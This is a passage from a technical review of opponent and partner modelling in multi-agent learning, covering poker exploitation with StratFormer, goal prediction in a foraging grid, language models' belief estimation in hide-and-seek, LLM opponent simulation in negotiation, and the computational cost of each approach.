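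Alon and colleagues tested this in a zero-sum game and in repeated bargaining over how to split a sum of money. The defence led to fairer outcomes and less exploitation. A cleverer opponent can plan for the test, but it has to stay close enough to the expected behaviour to pass, which limits what it can gain. An oversensitive test would also flag honest partners as deceptive. No test of this kind can detect Gan and colleagues' attacker, because its behaviour fits its false type perfectly.

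### Exploiting an opponent and limiting the risk

In two-player zero-sum games such as two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average, whatever the opponent does, but it wins less than it could against a weak opponent. A best response wins more, but can lose heavily if the model of the opponent is wrong or the opponent was pretending. One compromise is to choose between the two strategies at random before each hand, playing the best response with probability q. If the best response gains 0.8 per hand when the model is right and loses at most 2 when it is wrong, then q = 0.1 gives an average gain of 0.08 per hand or an average loss of at most 0.2.

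Caen, Winands and Soemers (2026), in *StratFormer*, train a transformer to make this compromise for each opponent. It plays the small game of Leduc poker. Its input includes both players' decisions and how often the opponent has folded, called and raised in different circumstances. In the first phase of training, it learns to predict its opponents while the equilibrium strategy chooses the moves. In the second, it learns to imitate a mixture of the equilibrium strategy, with weight λ, and the best response, with weight 1 − λ, where

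λ = 0.35 · max(0, 1 − ε/0.40).

Here ε is the opponent's *exploitability*, the amount per hand that a perfect response would win from it, measured in big blinds (a standard poker stake). The equilibrium strategy gets a weight of 0.22 when ε is 0.15, and zero when ε is 0.40 or more. Caen and colleagues made 50 opponents for training by distorting the equilibrium strategy in different directions, and made 12 new ones for testing in the same way.

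| Opponent | Exploitability | StratFormer's gain over equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|
| Raises wildly | 1.26 | +0.821 |
| Loose and aggressive | 0.60 | +0.193 |
| Folds too much | 0.48 | +0.084 |
| Calls too much | 0.53 | +0.013 |
| Slightly too passive | 0.15 | −0.058 |
| Calls slightly too much | 0.23 | −0.171 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 0 | −0.050 |

StratFormer gained against 8 of the 12 opponents, and its average gain across all 12 was 0.106 big blinds per hand. But almost two-thirds of the total came from the opponent that raises wildly, and the average across the other 11 was 0.041. StratFormer seems to have bluffed too often against the opponent that calls slightly too much, although that opponent rarely folds. StratFormer predicted its opponents reasonably well, so turning those predictions into good play was the harder part.

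The equilibrium weight made a difference. A version trained without it or separate phases gained about as much on average but lost twice as much against the equilibrium strategy. A version with a constant weight of 0.5 lost nothing against that strategy, but on average it did worse than equilibrium play against the other opponents.

Caen and colleagues describe StratFormer as nearly as safe as equilibrium play because it loses only 0.05 per hand to the equilibrium strategy. This is a poor test of safety, since the equilibrium strategy doesn't try to exploit anyone. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium strategy but loses every round to an opponent who always chooses paper. Caen and colleagues didn't report the relevant figure, which is how much StratFormer would lose to an opponent trained to beat it. Such an opponent might raise wildly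 for a hundred hands and then change its style. Caen and colleagues leave formal limits on losses and opponents that switch during a match to future work.

### Which guarantees survive

Albrecht and colleagues' theorem that predictions become accurate still applies to an agent that switches or learns, if the pool contains the right rule for switching or learning. Even then, the ego agent learns only the probability of a switch, not when it will happen. *Efficiently detecting switches against non-stationary opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues, 2017) proves that DriftER detects switches to unknown strategies with high probability. The same researchers' R-MAX#, from *An exploration strategy facing non-stationary agents* (2017), is guaranteed to detect a switch and learn a new model from a finite amount of data. It does this by continuing to explore, which means continually giving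 up some reward.

Ghosh and colleagues' bound on the loss from a wrong estimate assumes that the partner follows the policy its reward implies, both now and later. A partner that changes its aims violates this assumption from then on, and a partner that is still learning violates it from the start. With a deceptive partner, the bound still holds in principle if the partner never drops the pretence and the designer uses the false reward only as a description of the partner's policy, but the error in the estimated reward can be arbitrarily large.

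Only guarantees that don't depend on a model of the other agent still hold when that agent changes, learns or conceals its aims. In a zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategy keeps its guaranteed average payoff against any such opponent. An assistant has no equivalent strategy, because the policy with the best guaranteed result may be to do nothing.

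## What modelling the other agent gains and costs

An ego agent that models its partner may earn more reward than one that doesn't, but the model may not be the reason. A modelling network also adds memory and computation and changes how the ego agent trains, and any of these could raise its score. An ego agent can also choose well without an accurate model. In the earlier example with the bold and cautious responses, an ego agent that is 75% sure of type A plays the same way as one that is 99% sure. ReCollab's results in Overcooked showed that a more accurate model doesn't always lead to more reward.

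### Predicting an opponent's destination

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) studies a game in which two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. The first agent to reach an item gets 1 point, or each gets half a point if they arrive together. The agents can't see through walls, and fog limits their view to two cells when thick and five when thin. One map has five items close together, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. Both maps are symmetrical, so equally good players would each get half the food, worth 2.5 points on the dense map and 3.5 on the scattered one. This half share is the *value* of the game.

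The ego agent uses a transformer to predict which cell the opponent is heading for. An opponent that wants food two cells up and two cells to the right can take six four-step routes, so its destination is easier to predict than its exact moves. Yu, Jiang and Lu made the same argument in *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference*. In their foraging game, agents that predicted goals scored about the same as agents that predicted actions, but finished in fewer steps.

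Petran and Edelkamp's transformer uses up to 50 of the ego agent's past observations to estimate the probability that each cell is the opponent's destination. To train it, a program labels every step of each finished game with the food that the opponent reached next. The probabilities are an extra input to the network that estimates the value of the ego agent's moves. The baseline agent has the same value network without this input. Both agents train against an opponent that heads for the nearest food and gives up on it if the other player seems closer.

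The transformer first had to train on games between scripted players. Without this step, its early predictions were useless, so the value network learned to ignore them and never started using them.

On the scattered map, the ego agent with predictions earned 95% of the game's value in thick fog and 99.9% in thin fog, compared with 77% and 88% for the baseline. On the dense map, the advantage was at most 0.23 points wherever the baseline trained successfully. Losing a race matters little there because there is more food nearby.

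The advantage also depended on the opponent. Against one that picked food at random, the predictions added 0.31 points in thick fog and 0.52 in thin fog. Neither agent had trained against this opponent, but the first stage of the transformer's training had included this type of player, so it was new only to the value network.

Another opponent could see through the fog and raced to whatever food was nearest to the ego agent. Against this tracker, the predictions added only 0.12 and 0.02 points, less than the variation between runs. Petran and Edelkamp explain that the tracker's destination depends on the ego agent's position, which the ego agent already knows.

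### Steadier training or inference during play

Predictions could help the value network learn good behaviour during training, or help the ego agent anticipate where its particular opponent is going during play. To separate these effects, Petran and Edelkamp replaced every predicted probability with zero after training. Any advantage over the baseline that remains must come from training, because the ego agent no longer has the predictions, while any that disappears probably came from using them during play.

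They applied the test to two ways of training the value network. In one-step training, each value estimate depends on the next reward and the estimated value of the next state. In three-step training, it depends on the next three rewards and the estimated value of the state that follows, so the network learns about distant food faster. The table shows the ego agent's advantage in points over the baseline on the scattered map, before and after blanking.

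| Opponent | Fog | Three-step training | One-step training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Thick | +0.64 → −0.47 | +0.71 → +0.28 |
| Used in training | Thin | +0.41 → −0.07 | +1.50 → +0.84 |
| Picks food at random | Thick | +0.31 → −0.37 | +0.66 → +0.42 |
| Picks food at random | Thin | +0.52 → +0.28 | +1.16 → +0.92 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 → −0.26 | +0.52 → +0.52 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 → −0.10 | +1.13 → +0.87 |

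With three-step training, the advantage disappeared in five of the six cases, which suggests that the ego agent was using its predictions during play. With one-step training, part or all of the advantage remained in every case, but the baseline often trained badly. One baseline run in thick fog collapsed completely and is omitted from the table, and all three in thin fog finished below half the game's value. The agent with predictions never collapsed. This difference explains how it could beat the baseline against the tracker after one-step training, even though predicting the tracker's destination is nearly pointless.

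Petran and Edelkamp acknowledge that some of the drop may be a reaction to unfamiliar input, because probabilities always add up to 1 and the value network never saw a map of zeros in training. After three-step training in thick fog, the blanked agent scored 2.23 against the training opponent, below the baseline's 2.69, although neither had any predictions. A fairer test would replace the predictions with a map from a different game, much as Grover and colleagues gave their wrestlers the embedding of a randomly chosen opponent.

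The baseline also lacked the 50 past observations that the transformer reads, so some of the benefit may come from memory rather than from predicting the opponent. MeLIBA's lead over RL² in Treasure Hunt suggests that memory doesn't explain every gain from modelling another agent, but Petran and Edelkamp didn't test this with a baseline that had memory.

A much simpler aid also provided some of the same benefit. When both agents received a running estimate of where the food and the opponent were, the advantage against the training opponent, averaged over both ways of training, fell from 0.96 to 0.04 points in thin fog and from 0.90 to 0.60 in thick fog. The evidence for real inference is therefore strongest when the ego agent can see little and the opponent has goals of its own. This evidence comes from only three training runs per setting in one small game.

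### Better play without accurate beliefs

Petran and Edelkamp tested only predictions of where the opponent was going. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) also tests whether language models can tell what an opponent believes. The models play 50 rounds of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains 1 point for choosing the hider's place and loses 1 otherwise, and the hider's points are the reverse.

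The simplest of the three main opponents learns how often the language model chooses each place. The second assumes that the language model learns in the same way, and the third reasons one level deeper. All three are programs, so in every round the researchers can see how likely the opponent is to choose each place and what it expects the language model to do.

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, lost 13.5 points per match as seeker and 14.4 as hider against the deepest of these opponents. After training on examples of good moves, it gained 2.3 as seeker and lost 1.2 as hider. But a player who chooses at random averages zero against any opponent, so the model may have learned mainly to be less predictable, which requires no understanding of the opponent.

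A second version, trained to write down the opponent's strategy and next move before choosing its own, also played better in both roles. Its reports of what the opponent believed had a mean squared error of 0.016, worse than the 0.011 it would have got by always answering 50%. In another experiment, reinforcement learning produced answers that were consistent but inaccurate about the opponent. Each step followed from the previous one more than 99% of the time, but the initial predictions were again worse than a constant 50%.

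Xie and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B directly on the opponent's true action probabilities. Its squared error was 0.012 (a typical miss of 11 percentage points) when they told it the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 (23 points) when they didn't. Always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.059 on an earlier set of matches, so without that information the model was barely better than this constant guess.

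Leaving the description out of half the training examples reduced the error on predictions made without it by about a third, compared with the same amount of training that always included it. Predictions improved for the two deeper opponents but got worse for the simplest one.

GPT-5.4, a much larger model, had a similar difficulty. Its reports of the opponent's beliefs had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess of 50%. A small predictor trained for this game made much better forecasts of the opponent's moves from the same observations, so the history did contain useful information. GPT-5.4 could also do the calculations, since it worked out the correct action probability almost every time when it was given the opponent's exact rules.

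GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of decisions when it estimated the opponent's belief itself, and in 96.3% when Xie and colleagues supplied the true belief. Beliefs taken from other matches didn't have this benefit, so the content of the belief mattered. However, knowing the true belief makes the game very easy, because GPT-5.4 then needs only one rule to choose well: whether seeking or hiding, do the opposite of what the opponent expects.

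The samples are small. The two percentages are 36 and 52 correct choices out of 54, from six matches, and they measure agreement with the best action on recorded histories, not points won in live play. The rise from 0.012 to 0.052 comes from 540 decisions by one fine-tuned model. The withheld description also included the opponent's starting values and an outline of its internal state, so we can't tell which part of the information mattered. GPT-5.4 was the only leading model in these prediction tests, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results are good evidence against using a score in a two-choice game as a measure of understanding, since any prediction on the correct side of 50% leads to the same move.

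### Giving language models an explicit opponent model

Some methods from 2026 give a language model an explicit representation of the opponent and no further training. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SOM*, have GPT-4o draw a graph of how the opponent makes decisions. After every move by the opponent, GPT-4o

1. writes an explanation of how the opponent got from what it saw to what it did;
2. extracts the intermediate steps, such as a belief about the other players;
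3. adds these steps to the graph, or increases their count if they are already there;
4. deletes the steps with the lowest counts.

GPT-4o predicts the next move by working through the graph one step at a time, using examples of earlier reasoning that led to correct predictions.

In a game where players try to guess 80% of the group's average number, SOM won 53% of games on average. The next best method, which prompts the model to reason about what others think it will do, won 45%, and GPT-4o without any special method won 8%. In an auction game where players bid for water to stay alive, SOM survived 7.8 rounds on average, compared with 7.1 for the next best method.

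Better prediction explains only part of the gain. In the guessing game, using a graph that linked observations directly to actions gave an average prediction error of 30.4% and a win rate of 19%. Adding intermediate steps lowered the error only to 27.1% but raised the win rate to 51%. The full system had an error of 25.3% and won 61% of games. Another model can also use the information in the graph. LLaMA-3-8B, a weaker model, increased its win rate against the same opponent from 7% to 31% when given a finished graph and its examples.

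The researchers caution that the links in the graph are inferred dependencies, not verified causes of the opponent's behaviour. The examples have a similar problem, because the system keeps the reasoning behind any correct prediction, even one that was right by luck.

In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the language model acts out the opponent instead. The agent negotiates with the same opponent many times. On each turn, it generates several strategies and writes a message for each. It then simulates how the conversation would continue after each message, with a second copy of the model reading the past negotiations and playing the opponent. The agent sends the message that led to the best simulated result.

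They tested this with three models, each in four roles. Simulation gave the largest gain in 11 of the 12 cases, although some of the margins were tiny. One alternative had a language model rate the messages without simulating the opponent. With Qwen3 as the buyer, rating raised the average reward by 4.1 on the researchers' scale and simulation raised it by 10.0. With Qwen3 as the seller, the gains were 18.1 and 18.5, so rating alone gave nearly all of the benefit.

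Liu and colleagues also checked the opponent model by comparing the message it ranked highest with the one that simulations using the real opponent ranked highest. The two agreed more often as the history grew, which is more direct evidence of learning about the opponent than a higher reward.

Liu and colleagues also bound the harm from a poor simulation. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the opponent has five turns, and the model's probabilities for each turn are wrong by at most 0.02 in total variation, the largest error in the probability of any set of replies. The simulated value of a plan differs from its true value by at most 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. Liu and colleagues state that the plan with the highest simulated value is also at most 0.1 worse than the truly best plan. The safe bound is 0.2, because the agent might overrate the plan it chooses by 0.1 and underrate the best plan by 0.1.

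Simulation takes a lot of computation. With Gemini, four candidate messages raised the reward by 12.1 but used about 11 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that language models process) as an ordinary reply. Ten candidates used about 29 times as many tokens as an ordinary reply and raised the reward by 12.7, only 0.6 more than four candidates did.

A language model can also supply evidence for an ordinary Bayesian belief. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) keeps a finite list of possible preferences and updates their probabilities using both the opponent's offers and what it says. The designer can read this belief directly, but the list grows factorially with the number of issues, from 120 possible importance rankings for five issues to 40,320 for eight.

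### What each approach costs

No published experiment seems to compare all four approaches on the same task. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (2019) comes closest. It compares a robot that learns to act without modelling the person, one that learns the person's policy, and one that assumes the person is pursuing a reward with unknown parameters. It doesn't test policy pools, embeddings or meta-learning. The table below therefore combines results from different games, so it can't show which approach is best. Its last row is a rough count for the fruit grid.

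| | Reward estimation | Policy pool | Policy embedding | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needed before deployment | A model of the game and of how rewards produce actions | Candidate policies and a response to each | Recorded games by many agents, and training for the responses | Many training partners and long training |
| Computation per move | Repeated planning, unless updates are rare | One multiplication per candidate, but far more to plan ahead | A pass through two small networks | A pass through one larger network |
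| Observations of a new partner | Dozens to 500,000 moves, depending on the estimator | Dozens of moves, if the pool has a close match | Often one to five episodes | A few moves to about 15 episodes |
| Output | θ, or a belief over θ | A probability for each candidate | A short vector, sometimes with its uncertainty | A belief, a memory or just an action |
| Readability | High | High, if the candidates are easy to describe | Low without labels | Low, unless the network outputs a belief |
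| Typical failure | A wrong θ, because the decision model is wrong or several rewards fit | Near certainty about a wrong candidate | A new agent's vector lands among familiar ones | Adapts as if the partner came from the training population |
| Fruit grid, multiplications per move | 1,000 on average, or 500,000 if θ changes after every move | 81 | 8,000 | 24,000 |

For reward estimation, one pass through the equations for Q and V takes at most 625 multiplications: 25 cells, times five actions, times up to five possible next cells. With a discount factor of 0.99, each pass removes about 1% of the remaining error, so reducing the error to less than a thousandth of its initial size takes 700 passes, or about 440,000 multiplications. Predicting how often the other agent would visit each fruit in 500 steps takes about 60,000 more. Each adjustment of θ therefore requires about half a million multiplications.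 The estimator that Ghosh and colleagues used adjusts θ once per 500-step episode, which averages about 1,000 multiplications per move.

Solving for all 81 policies in the pool takes about 35 million multiplications before deployment. With either approach, the ego agent can look up its own action if the designer has stored a best response to each value of θ. Computing one best response over the 625 joint states takes about 55 million multiplications, and all 81 take about 4.4 billion.

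The counts for the other two approaches assume small networks. An encoder with 30 inputs for the partner's cell and move, 64 hidden units and a two-number output vector needs 2,048 multiplications, and a policy network the size of AdaptDQN's needs another 5,968. For meta-learning, a simple recurrent network with a memory of 128 numbers, the size RL² used in the Game of Chicken, needs about 24,000. Training takes far more computation. AdaptDQN, for example, was trained for 50 million iterations.

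An ordinary computer can do half a million multiplications in about a millisecond, so computation during play hardly matters in the fruit grid. It matters more in larger problems. On a 50-by-50 grid, each adjustment of θ would take about 100 times as much computation, and each best response about 10,000 times as much. The computation needed to update a pool doesn't depend on the size of the grid, but the pool becomes unmanageable as the number of reward parameters grows.

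*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes a similar trade-off. Copying behaviour takes a lot of data, while inferring goals from it takes a lot of computation during use. The paper's method, ROTE, has a language model write short programs that could explain the few moves seen so far. In the fruit grid, one such program could be "walk round the edge". ROTE predicted behaviour well in grid games and a household robot simulator, and it scaled more efficiently than the two alternatives, even when the real agent wasn't following a known program.

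When an assistant models its user, the biggest drawback may be how much of the user's time it takes. At one move per second, a user would need almost six days without a break to make the 500,000 moves in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment. A good policy pool or Bayesian reward estimation may need only a few dozen moves, which would take about a minute.
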